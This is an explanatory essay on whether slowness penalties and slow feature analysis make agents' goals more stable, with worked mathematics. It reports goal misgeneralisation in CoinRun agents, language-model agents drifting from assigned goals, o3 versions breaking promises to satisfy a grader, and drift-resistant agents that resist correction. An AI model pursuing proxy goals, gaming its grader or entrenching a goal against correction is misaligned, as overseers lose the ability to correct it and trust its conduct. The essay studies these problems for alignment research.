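# Does forcing slowly changing internal representations make an agent's goals more stable?

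## Slow representations, goals and what stability would mean

Slow representation learning methods train a neural network so that its internal variables change little from one moment to the next. They rely on a *temporal coherence prior*, the assumption that what matters in the world changes gradually. For example, a camera's pixels change with every small movement, even though the room around it stays the same. One method, slow feature analysis (SFA), finds the functions of an input that vary most slowly, excluding functions that are constant or duplicate one another. Other methods add a *slowness penalty*, a training term that penalises changes in the network's internal variables between neighbouring time steps. When the network controls an agent, a system that acts in an environment, this training might also make the agent's goals more stable, which could be good or bad depending on what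 those goals are.

### An agent that ran past its coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many such levels with the coin always against the right-hand wall, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

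The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to increase *reward*, which in this game is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The policy is a neural network. Part of it acts as an *encoder*, which turns the pixels on the screen into *latent variables*, or latents. These are numbers inside the network that summarise the input but are not themselves observed. The rest of the network picks an action from the latents. Moving the coin created a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it later meets. Running right was a *proxy*, a feature or goal that coincided with reward in training but is not what the designers wanted.

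The outcome was *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent under distribution shift but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Falling into the lava or getting stuck would instead be an ordinary failure of competence. The reward was correctly specified, since throughout the experiment the agent received it only for getting the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent that pursues a proxy goal can pass training. Scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a level is *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall more than some amount C short of the best true score there. If a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always follows the proxy falls short by at most α on average in training. It therefore passes if training stops once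 the agent is within ε of the best possible score and α is no larger than ε. If a larger fraction β of levels are distinguishing in deployment, the same agent can fall short by more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, its average shortfall is at most 0.01 in training but can exceed 0.45 in deployment.

In the extreme case, α is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for this case: if two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation but diverge later, selecting only for good training performance may produce a capable agent with either goal.

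A small share of distinguishing levels can fix the problem, though the share needed varies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, agents trained in the standard way kept misgeneralising until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough.

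### The hope and the worry

The reason to hope that slow representations would help is clearest in agents that start with the right goal and then lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They gave language models a simulated fund to manage and an instruction such as minimising the carbon emissions of its holdings, then sent them news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured profit. Every model they evaluated drifted to some degree. If a slowly changing representation held the assigned goal, a series of emails ought to have less effect on it.

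The latent might hold a wrong goal just as firmly, because a slowness penalty doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited Goal Drift* that people could pressure a drift-prone language model agent into harmful actions, while a drift-resistant one may lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction.

### Three things that can be slow

"Slow" can describe three different parts of such a system, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

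*Slow features* are latents that describe the world and change little from step to step within an episode (one run of the task). For a passenger on a train, the kind of countryside is a slow feature because it takes an hour to change from plain to hills, while the poles beside the track pass quickly.

A *slow goal variable* is a latent variable that represents what the agent is pursuing and resists change within an episode. A shopper who came in for milk and still intends to buy it after walking past the bakery has something like this.

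*Slow weights* are network parameters, or the encoder they define, that change little from one training update to the next. Similarly, a driver who moves from Britain to France keeps looking the wrong way at junctions for weeks, and each day's driving changes the habit a little.

The CoinRun agent illustrates the difference between a slow goal variable, slow features and slow weights. Its network was feedforward, so it computed each action afresh and carried no memory from frame to frame. It therefore had no goal variable to slow down, and its tendency to run right lay in its weights. Slow features would not obviously have helped, because neither the coin nor the end wall moves during a level, and a preference for slowly changing features gives no reason to pick one over the other. Slowing changes to the weights would matter only during training, and would preserve whichever tendency the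 agent learned first.

The effect of a slow variable also depends on how broad a goal it represents. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had been destroyed, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. A slow variable representing "get shields" would make this mistake worse, while one representing "score well" would do no harm.

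### Three meanings of a stable goal

"Stable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that an agent pursues the same goal when given new inputs. The CoinRun agent was very stable in this sense, since it ran right in training and still ran right when the coin was moved. Goal misgeneralisation requires this sort of stability, because an agent whose behaviour became incoherent under distribution shift would not count as competently pursuing any goal.

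Stability can also mean that the goal survives further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that maze agents' early goals persisted after training on a new one. This persistence is good if the early goal was right and the later training was bad. *Entrenchment* is when an early goal persists despite evidence or training that should have changed it.

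Evidence can also fail to change an agent's goal within a single episode. Shah and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it learned to do by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward.

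Third, stability can mean that the agent keeps the goal its designers intend. People who ask for stable goals usually want this, and neither of the other two kinds of stability is enough to ensure it on its own.

| | The goal stays the same | The goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Right goal** | Good: an agent trained to fetch the coin still fetches it when the coin moves | Harmful: a fund manager told to cut emissions drifts towards profit |
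| **Wrong goal** | Harmful: an agent runs past the coin, and further training fails to correct it | Good if the new goal is the right one: training on moved coins teaches the agent to fetch them |

A slowness penalty on the goal variable pushes the goal to be more stable, but does not make it more likely to be right. Suppose the goal is right with probability p when the penalty takes hold. If it is right, the added stability prevents an average harm D from drift. If it is wrong, the added stability causes an average harm E by blocking correction. The net benefit is pD − (1 − p)E, so if D and E are equal, stability does more good than harm only when the goal is more likely right than wrong. This calculation is crude, but it captures most of the disagreement. Optimists about slowness think p is high by the time it matters, or that E is small because correction can still get through.

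The goal an agent should pursue can also change partway through a task. Menon and colleagues had models run the same kind of simulated fund for profit for 15 steps, then changed the standing instruction to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models they tested switched immediately. In one valid sense, the models that kept pursuing profit were the stable ones, even though profit was the wrong goal from step 16 on.

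### How researchers measure a goal

The usual method is to separate cues that went together in training, as moving the coin does, and see which one the agent follows. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young measured such preferences systematically. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the others, which suggests that the agents had fairly coherent preferences even among objects they had never trained on.

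Researchers often can't test a language model's goal by moving an object such as a coin, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs instead. They tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, did what their developers wanted or what the grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training, would reward. These two motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents that separated the motives. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. A late version of the model broke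 an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time.

Without a separation of this kind, behaviour can mislead in several ways, one of which is luck. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the coin experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That is weak evidence of even partial success, because the coin was often on the agent's route anyway, and a simple policy that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%.

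Several proxies can also fit the same behaviour. "Run right" and "go to the end wall" both describe the CoinRun agent, and Langosco and colleagues could separate them only by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced different proxies in two parts of the same agent.

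Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In their example, an AI chooses treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure, and it has learned the treatments' effects correctly. If patients are then given a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, two internal models of the world can match everything observed so far and still favour opposite treatments for these patients. An observer can sometimes rule out a decision, more easily when the new condition was already common in the data, but can't rule out any decision in this example.

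The alternative is to read the latents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. Partway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and looked at the point where the agent had to choose between cheese and corner. Its preferred move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation in one channel often sent the agent towards the corresponding location in the maze. These latents therefore influence behaviour, but the agent could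 encode where the cheese was and still walk to the corner, so a latent that tracks a possible goal is weaker evidence that the agent will pursue it than it may seem.

Latents can also help explain failures. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid and trained a classifier, called a probe, to recover the model's map of the grid from its latents. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, so many errors looked more like mistaken beliefs about the grid than a missing goal. Changing behaviour through the latents was harder than reading them. Editing a single layer had no effect in preliminary tests, and only editing all layers at once changed the model's behaviour.

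In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer small machines whose current state was hidden, and checked both how much reward the agents earned and whether their latents encoded the state. Agents did sometimes earn high reward without encoding the state, but rarely. On 86 of 103 machines from a particularly difficult class, agents failed to encode the state, and most of those agents also earned little reward. Behaviour is therefore decent evidence of what an agent encodes much of the time, at least in tasks this small.

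*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) defends the view that neither watching behaviour nor probing internal states measures goal-directedness objectively. Shah and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by defining a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as solving, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. This definition works well for describing the CoinRun agent, but it is not enough for testing a slow goal variable, because the penalty acts on latents. Such a test needs a choice that separates the intended goal from its proxies, and evidence that the latent that became slow is one that drives the choice.

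## What slow feature analysis selects

The exact training objective and what changes slowly in the training data determine which latent a slowness penalty makes slow. The objective of slow feature analysis is short enough to write out in full, and in simple cases you can work out by hand which features it will keep.

### The slowness principle

Geoffrey Hinton described the idea in 1989, and several researchers soon turned it into algorithms. Földiák (1991), for example, in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, trained a network on sequences of patterns moving across a simulated retina. The network learned to recognise a pattern wherever it fell on the retina. Laurenz Wiskott introduced SFA itself in 1998, and Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, developed it into a model of the visual system.

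In *Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott (2003) explains the reasoning behind the temporal coherence prior. The objects around us usually change over several seconds, but the light reaching a single receptor in the eye can change abruptly with a tiny eye movement. The brain has access only to the receptors' signals, but if it can find a function of them that varies slowly, that function probably reflects something about the environment.

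The assumption is reasonable, but lighting and background can change slowly too, just as objects do. SFA learns to ignore whatever changed quickly in training, and nothing in the method itself treats an object's identity as more important than its position. Wiskott and Sejnowski found that the same network could learn to ignore an object's position, size, rotation, contrast or (less well) illumination, depending only on the training stimulus.

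### The objective and its constraints

SFA takes a sequence of observations x(t) and looks for functions g₁, g₂ and so on. Each function turns the current observation into one output, yᵢ(t) = gᵢ(x(t)). Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2018), in *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening*, write the objective for discrete time steps. With angle brackets for an average over time, it is to minimise

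Δ(yᵢ) = ⟨(yᵢ(t+1) − yᵢ(t))²⟩

subject to three constraints:

- ⟨yᵢ⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨yᵢ²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for i ≠ j (no correlation between outputs)

Without constraints, the best solution is *collapse*, in which a latent is slow because it is constant. The unit-variance constraint, ⟨y²⟩ = 1, rules this out only in combination with zero mean, because an output stuck at 1 also satisfies it and never changes. *Understanding Slow Feature Analysis* (Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2008) dropped the zero-mean constraint to simplify the mathematics, and the slowest function was then the constant one. Unit variance also fixes the output's scale. Otherwise, halving every value would cut Δ to a quarter without changing what the output encodes.

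Requiring the outputs to be uncorrelated prevents them from duplicating one another. If each output only has to be uncorrelated with the ones before it, the requirement also orders them from slowest to fastest. y₁ is the slowest function available, y₂ is the slowest that is uncorrelated with y₁, and so on.

Schüler and colleagues tested the effect of removing constraints by training a linear model to extract six slow features from a synthetic 500-dimensional signal. With no constraints, all six outputs became a noisy constant. With only the unit-variance constraint, the model extracted the slowest features several times. With all the constraints approximately enforced, it found six different signals about as slow as those in the exact solution.

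SFA computes its averages over all the training data, so a feature that never varied in training can't have unit variance, and no output can represent it. In the original CoinRun training levels, "the coin is at the wall" would have been constant, so SFA would have excluded it. The features that score best stay fixed for a long time and then change, for instance once per episode.

Each output also depends only on the current observation. As Sprekeler and Wiskott point out, SFA therefore can't produce a slow output by averaging over recent inputs and has to find something in the input that already changes slowly. If that thing changes suddenly, the output changes with it in a single step, so a slow goal variable needs a further mechanism, such as memory.

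### Solving it step by step

*Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a page from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, illustrates the algorithm with a point that rocks quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola drifts slowly up and down. The inputs are the point's coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the slow feature is the parabola's height, h. If the curve is x₂ = x₁² + h, then h = x₂ − x₁², which is not a weighted sum of the inputs. In its original form, SFA finds h in four steps, without gradual training.

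1. **Expand.** Compute all products of the inputs up to some degree. For degree two these are x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The height h is now a weighted sum of the components.
2. **Whiten.** Shift, rotate and rescale the expanded data so that it has zero mean and a variance of 1 in every direction, with no correlation between perpendicular directions. Any set of perpendicular directions now satisfies all the constraints, so only slowness is left to optimise.
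3. **Take differences.** Subtract each whitened data point from the next one.
4. **Keep the directions of least change.** Find the directions in which these differences are smallest on average, and project the whitened data onto them.

The last step is a standard problem in linear algebra. Let C be the matrix of average products between the components of the differences. Projecting the whitened data onto a unit vector w gives an output with Δ = wᵀCw. Wiskott shows that Δ is smallest when w is the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue, and that Δ then equals that eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue gives the second output, and so on. Wiskott and Sejnowski could therefore guarantee the best solution within the chosen family of functions, which is usually not possible for a neural network.

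The drawback is that the expansion can be very large. Schüler and colleagues calculate that expanding a greyscale image of 180 by 90 pixels to degree two gives more than 131 million components. One can instead apply SFA in stages to small patches, but each stage then keeps the features that are slow locally, which may not be the ones useful to later stages.

### Slowness penalties in neural networks

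A neural network can learn its own nonlinear functions, so it needs no fixed expansion, but it still needs something to prevent collapse. Schüler and colleagues kept the original constraints and added a final layer that approximately whitens the network's outputs. Every operation in that layer is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the whole network through it. On artificially distorted signals, training one network this way gave its outputs an average Δ of 0.0009, compared with 0.18 when they solved for one layer at a time.

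Most other methods replace the constraints with extra terms in the training loss. A contrastive loss compares pairs of observations. *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (Goroshin, Bruna and colleagues, 2014) gives a version in which the penalty for two neighbouring video frames is the distance between their latents. For two frames that are not neighbours, the penalty is max(0, m − distance), which pushes their latents apart until the distance is at least a margin m. A constant encoder would incur a penalty of m for every such pair, so it no longer minimises the loss.

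Goroshin and colleagues considered this protection weak. The margin term only rules out the constant solution. It doesn't otherwise make the latents informative, and points can easily be far apart in a space with many dimensions. They replaced it with a reconstruction term, which requires a decoder to rebuild each frame from the encoder's hidden activations. This preserves information about the input, but it measures error in pixels, so a small coin adds much less to the error than a large wall.

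Contrastive forms have remained popular. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) applies one to simulated human visual experience, using only the area near the centre of gaze. It trains the encoder to match two frames from a short time window in the same recording with each other rather than with other images in the batch.

Another option is to turn the SFA constraints into soft penalties. In *Temporal Regularized Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained a network on a stream of handwritten digits with three terms. One penalises change between successive activations, another pushes a neuron's activity away from its average when its variance falls too low, and the third discourages correlation between neurons. With all three terms, a simple linear classifier identified the digit from the latents 96.48% of the time. Without the variance term, the latents became almost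 constant and accuracy fell to 15.36%. Without the correlation term, training diverged in all five runs.

Preventing collapse doesn't determine which information the latents keep. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) studied this in world action models, which learn to predict a scene and to choose actions in it. The total variance of the latents is exactly the sum of the variance over time within recorded trajectories and the variance between the averages of different trajectories. In a baseline model, the share from variation over time shrank quickly during pretraining. The latents still differed from scene to scene, so by the usual test they had not collapsed. But they increasingly encoded what stayed fixed in a scene and lost information about what moved, which a robot needs to manipulate objects.

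### Three features competing for one output

For example, suppose an agent is walking towards a goal in a room, and its observations contain three independent features, each scaled to have zero mean and unit variance. The features are pixel noise, which takes a new random value at every step; the agent's position relative to the goal; and the colour of the walls, which takes a new random value every 100 steps.

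If r is the correlation between a feature's values at successive steps, its mean squared change is

⟨(y(t+1) − y(t))²⟩ = ⟨y(t+1)²⟩ + ⟨y(t)²⟩ − 2⟨y(t+1)y(t)⟩ = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

| Feature | Step-to-step correlation r | Mean squared change | Needed to reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 0 | 2 | No |
| Position relative to the goal | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Wall colour | 0.99 | 0.02 | No |

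An encoder with one output keeps only the wall colour. An output that combines noise, position and colour with weights a, b and c has unit variance if a² + b² + c² = 1, and its mean squared change is then 2a² + 0.2b² + 0.02c². This is smallest, at 0.02, when all the weight is on colour. Splitting the variance equally between position and colour gives 0.11, more than five times as much. An agent that saw the room only through the colour latent could not tell whether it was getting closer to the goal.

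Slow feature analysis doesn't use reward, so it preserves what the agent should care about only when that is among the slowest-changing features of the input. More precisely, an encoder with k outputs keeps a feature if fewer than k other uncorrelated functions of the input change more slowly.

With a second output, a linear encoder would keep both colour and position, but a nonlinear encoder could fill the extra output with another function of colour. Any function of wall colour changes only when the colour does. If there are ten possible colours, the encoder can construct nine uncorrelated functions of them (one is based on whether the wall is red), each scoring 0.02, so position would get only the tenth output.

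Sprekeler and Wiskott analysed the same effect for features that change smoothly. They proved that when the sources of the input are independent, the slowest output depends only on the slowest source. In the cases they covered, the source can be recovered from this output. Later outputs may be other functions of that source, which they call harmonics, or products of harmonics from several sources. For a source with a Gaussian distribution, the nth harmonic has n times the mean squared change of the first. If the source's mean squared change were a tenth of position's, its harmonics would fill the first nine outputs. For a uniform distribution, the mean squared change grows with the square of n, so only three outputs would come before position.

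A slow feature also has to be easy to recover from the input. In *The slowness principle*, Konen and Koch (2011) generated a rapidly fluctuating series from an equation with a parameter that drifted over time. The drift was the sum of two waves, one about ten times slower than the other. When both waves were relatively fast, SFA extracted the slower wave alone. When Konen and Koch slowed both waves down, it returned the sum instead. They argue that SFA could then reconstruct the slower wave only with a lot of noise, and noise counts as rapid change. SFA found the slower wave again when they gave it a longer stretch of the series or made the equation less chaotic.

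The same effect can occur in the room example. If more than about 9% of the variance in the recovered wall colour is fresh noise, its score rises above 0.2, and slow feature analysis selects position instead, provided position is recovered cleanly. Flickering light on the walls could help the agent by adding this noise, but it would be odd to rely on that.

A problem very like the wall-colour one occurs in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a maze. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to match nearby states from the same game and to separate states from different games. Each game had its own random arrangement of walls, so recognising the walls was enough to tell almost perfectly whether two states came from the same game. The latents mainly encoded the walls, and states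 from the same maze formed a tight cluster that was little use for planning a route to the solution.

Their remedy was to draw several pairs from each game, so that the encoder also had to distinguish distant moments in the same maze, where the walls are identical. In an idealised form, the new objective is a lower bound on I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. X and X₊ are nearby states, and C is everything that stays constant during a game. The objective rewards the encoder for capturing what nearby states have in common and penalises it for capturing whatever identifies the game. The method outperformed existing ones on four of five puzzle tasks.

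This remedy wouldn't suit every agent, though. Ziarko and colleagues count the target squares as part of C along with the walls, because both stay fixed during a game. Their planner can work without that information because it receives the finished position separately. An agent that had to read its goal off the board would lose the goal along with the distraction.

### When the goal is the slow thing

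The goal is often one of the slowest-changing features of the environment. Suppose a lamp in the room shines red or blue, chosen at random at the start of each 100-step episode, and its colour indicates which of two doors leads to the reward. This time the wall colour never changes. The distractions are pixel noise, which has a mean squared change of 2, and shadows, which have a step-to-step correlation of 0.5 and so score 1. The agent's position scores 0.2 as before. The lamp scores 0.02, the lowest of these, so an encoder with one output keeps it. The rest of the network then receives a signal about which door to choose that is unaffected by the noise and shadows.

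The arithmetic is the same as before, and only the environment has changed. In this room the slowness penalty does what its supporters hope for, without any labels or rewards. It discards position, but a second output would recover it, because a lamp with two colours can fill only one output. This works only if the lamp stays lit. If it flashed once at the start of the episode, no function of the current observation could recover its colour later, and the agent would need a memory.

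The lamp must also differ from other slow cues during training. If the carpet had always matched the lamp, an output that tracked the carpet would have had the same value at every step as one that tracked the lamp. Both would have scored 0.02, so SFA would not have favored either. The encoder might then track the carpet when the two no longer matched, and this representation could give the agent a proxy goal.

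Wiest's experiment tested slowness under favourable conditions. The stream showed 16 images of one digit, then 16 images of another, so the individual images changed quickly while the digit changed slowly. Wiest used the labels to arrange the images, but the training rule never used them directly. The trained network reached 96.48% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for an untrained network with random weights. Shuffling the stream, which removed the slow feature, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Slowness therefore helped only a little, even under these conditions. Classical SFA reached 90.07%, below the roughly 92.5% that a linear classifier achieved from the raw pixels. A version that trained all the layers together reached 98.41%, level with a network trained on the labels.

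How an agent moves can also determine whether its situation is favourable. Schüler and colleagues describe earlier work in which Franzius and others applied SFA to the view of a simulated animal moving through a three-dimensional space. The slow features encoded the animal's position, the direction it faced or the view in front of it, depending only on how it moved. This fits the theory, because position changes more slowly than head direction when an animal walks slowly and turns its head often, while head direction changes more slowly when it runs in long straight lines. To find food at a fixed place, the animal can use its position but not its head direction alone.

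Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) note in *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* that reinforcement learning researchers commonly collect the training data from a random walk, discard any reward, and fix the representation before the agent learns its task. Once the agent pursues a goal, it moves differently, and the features that were slowest during the random walk may no longer be the slowest or the ones it needs.

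## How a slow goal variable delays updating

An SFA encoder's output depends only on the current image, so if the lamp that indicates the rewarded door turns from red to blue halfway through an episode, the output changes in a single step. An agent can lag behind such a change only if it has a latent that carries over between steps and something that keeps this latent near its old value.

### Slow encoders and slow memories

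A slowness penalty applies only during training, so it affects later behaviour through the function the network has learned. In an encoder, that function turns the current image into latents. In a *recurrent* network, which passes latents from each time step to the next, it is an update rule that combines the previous latent with the current observation. Penalising changes in those latents favours rules that give the previous latent a lot of weight, and the agent still has such a rule when it later meets a goal that changes.

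Averaging over recent inputs doesn't help find features, since it makes any signal slower, even pure noise. Wiskott calls it "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness". But the agent has to combine present and past inputs when the lamp only flashes or each glimpse of it is unreliable. The weight it gives the past then determines how long it takes to respond to a change.

Many agents have both an encoder and a memory that it feeds. The encoder might register the blue lamp at once while the memory keeps holding "red door" for many steps, so measuring how quickly the encoder responds doesn't show how quickly the goal updates.

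### A penalty as a belief about change

How much weight should the past get? That depends on how often things change, and there is a precise sense in which a slowness penalty already contains an answer. Turner and Sahani (2007), in *A Maximum-Likelihood Interpretation for Slow Feature Analysis*, showed that linear SFA amounts to fitting a particular model of where the data came from. In this model, each hidden cause z drifts according to

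z(t) = λz(t−1) + Gaussian noise

and the observations are weighted sums of the causes. Each cause has its own λ, which is the correlation between its values at successive steps. A λ of 0.99 describes something like the wall colour in the earlier example, and a λ of 0 describes pixel noise. The maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the one under which the recorded data are most probable, recovers the same features as SFA.

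Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, note that the match is exact only in a limit where the observations contain no noise (the limit also involves a change to the drift, mainly to correct the scale). SFA can do without memory because, in this limit, the current observation reveals the causes perfectly and earlier observations add nothing. When there is noise, the best estimate has to combine earlier observations with the current one.

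Schüler and Wiskott extended the idea to nonlinear encoders. They assumed that each latent equals its previous value plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The training objective then splits into a term for reconstructing the observations and a penalty of

½ Σ ‖g(x(t)) − g(x(t−1))‖²

where g is the encoder. This is the usual slowness penalty, and it measures how improbable the latents' movements are under the assumed drift. Their encoder still sees only the current observation, though. The assumption about drift affects which features it learns, but nothing in the encoder weighs old evidence against new.

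*Recursive State Inference for Linear PASFA* (2025) argues that the standard estimates of slow features in a related probabilistic method are not optimal because they ignore how those features evolve. It instead estimates the features recursively, building each estimate on the last. This makes sense when observations are noisy, but it also turns a slow encoder into a memory that changes slowly.

### Two goals and unreliable evidence

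The delay is easiest to calculate for an agent with two possible goals, A and B. At each step, the agent receives an observation that points to the true goal with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2. An observation pointing to B is therefore four times as likely when the true goal is B as when it is A.

Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, give the Bayesian rule for such cases. Let h be the assumed probability that the goal switches between one observation and the next, and let R be the current odds in favour of A. Before the next observation arrives, the possibility of a switch reduces the agent's confidence, and the odds become

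R′ = ((1 − h)R + h) / (hR + (1 − h))

An observation pointing to A then multiplies R′ by 4, and one pointing to B divides it by 4.

After a long run of observations pointing to A, the odds stop growing because each step's discount cancels the new evidence. With h = 0.1, they settle at 27.1 to 1. If the next observation points to B, the discounted odds are (0.9 × 27.1 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 27.1 + 0.9) = 6.8, and dividing by 4 gives 1.7. A second observation pointing to B brings them to 0.38, so the agent now favours B. With h = 0.001, the odds settle at 2,997 to 1 and take much longer to reverse.

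| Observations in a row pointing to B | Odds for A if h = 0.1 | Odds for A if h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1 | 2,997 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 187 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 39.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 9.48 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The slower agent needs five contrary observations where the faster one needs two. In return, it makes far fewer false switches. If the goal is still A, the probability that two given observations in a row both point to B is 0.2² = 0.04, and for five it is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. Over a long stretch with no real change, runs of at least two begin about three times every 100 steps, and runs of at least five about once every 3,900. (Some mixed sequences can also tip the odds, so false switches are a little more common than this.)

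The delay grows slowly as h falls. However confident the agent was, the possibility of a switch limits R′ to (1 − h)/h, which is 9 when h = 0.1 and 999 when h = 0.001. Two contrary observations are enough to overturn odds of 9, since 4² = 16, and five are just enough to overturn odds of 999, since 4⁵ = 1,024. An agent that assumes a one-in-a-million chance of a switch per step needs only ten.

Clear evidence works faster still. With h = 0.001, a single observation more than 999 times as likely under B as under A reverses the odds immediately. An unmistakable instruction could therefore correct a goal that weak hints would take a while to shift, but only if the agent has learned how reliable the instruction is.

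The exception is h = 0, which removes the limit. An agent that starts from even odds and sees 100 observations pointing to A needs 101 pointing to B before it favours B. The more observations it has seen pointing to A, the longer it takes to switch, so its preference for A becomes entrenched.

### Averaging the past

Many memories are cruder than a Bayesian filter. A common one is the exponential smoother,

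z(t) = (1 − a)z(t−1) + a x(t)

which moves the latent z a fixed fraction a of the way towards each new reading x. A quadratic slowness penalty leads straight to it. Suppose that at each step we choose z to minimise (z − x(t))² + c(z − z(t−1))², where c is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = (x(t) + c z(t−1)) / (1 + c), which is the smoother with a = 1/(1 + c). A penalty of c = 1 gives a = 0.5, and c = 19 gives a = 0.05.

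If x suddenly jumps to a new value and stays there, the fraction of the gap that remains after n steps is (1 − a)ⁿ. With a = 0.5, half the gap has closed after one step. With a = 0.05, 0.95¹³ is 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.488, so it takes 14 steps. The benefit is again protection from noise. If each reading contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise variance in z is

a²σ²(1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …) = σ² a/(2 − a)

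| a | Penalty strength c | Steps to close half the gap | Steps to close 90% | Noise variance passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 14 | 45 | 2.6% |

Unlike the Bayesian rule, the smoother gives reliable and vague readings the same weight. Its delay is roughly proportional to 1/a, so dividing a by ten makes the delay about ten times longer.

Letting a vary can soften this trade-off. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes a model that sets a = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, where Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred and τ reflects the model's remaining uncertainty. When nothing surprising happens, Ω is near 0 and a is close to τ, say 0.05. If a surprising observation raises Ω to 0.9, a rises to 0.905 and the latent covers most of the distance in one step. However, Ω still depends on an assumed rate of change. The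 lower that rate, the more surprising an observation must be before the model treats it as a change.

### Charging for the size of a change or for the number

Whether a slow goal variable can switch cleanly also depends on how the penalty measures change. Suppose a latent has to move from 0 to 10. Under a quadratic penalty, one step of 10 incurs a penalty of 10² = 100, while ten steps of 1 incur 10 in total. The penalty therefore favors gradual movement, and an agent whose goal variable moves gradually will spend some time with a mixture of the two goals, or with the old one if it acts on whichever is closer. A quadratic penalty follows from assuming Gaussian drift, which makes small movements routine and large jumps extremely improbable.

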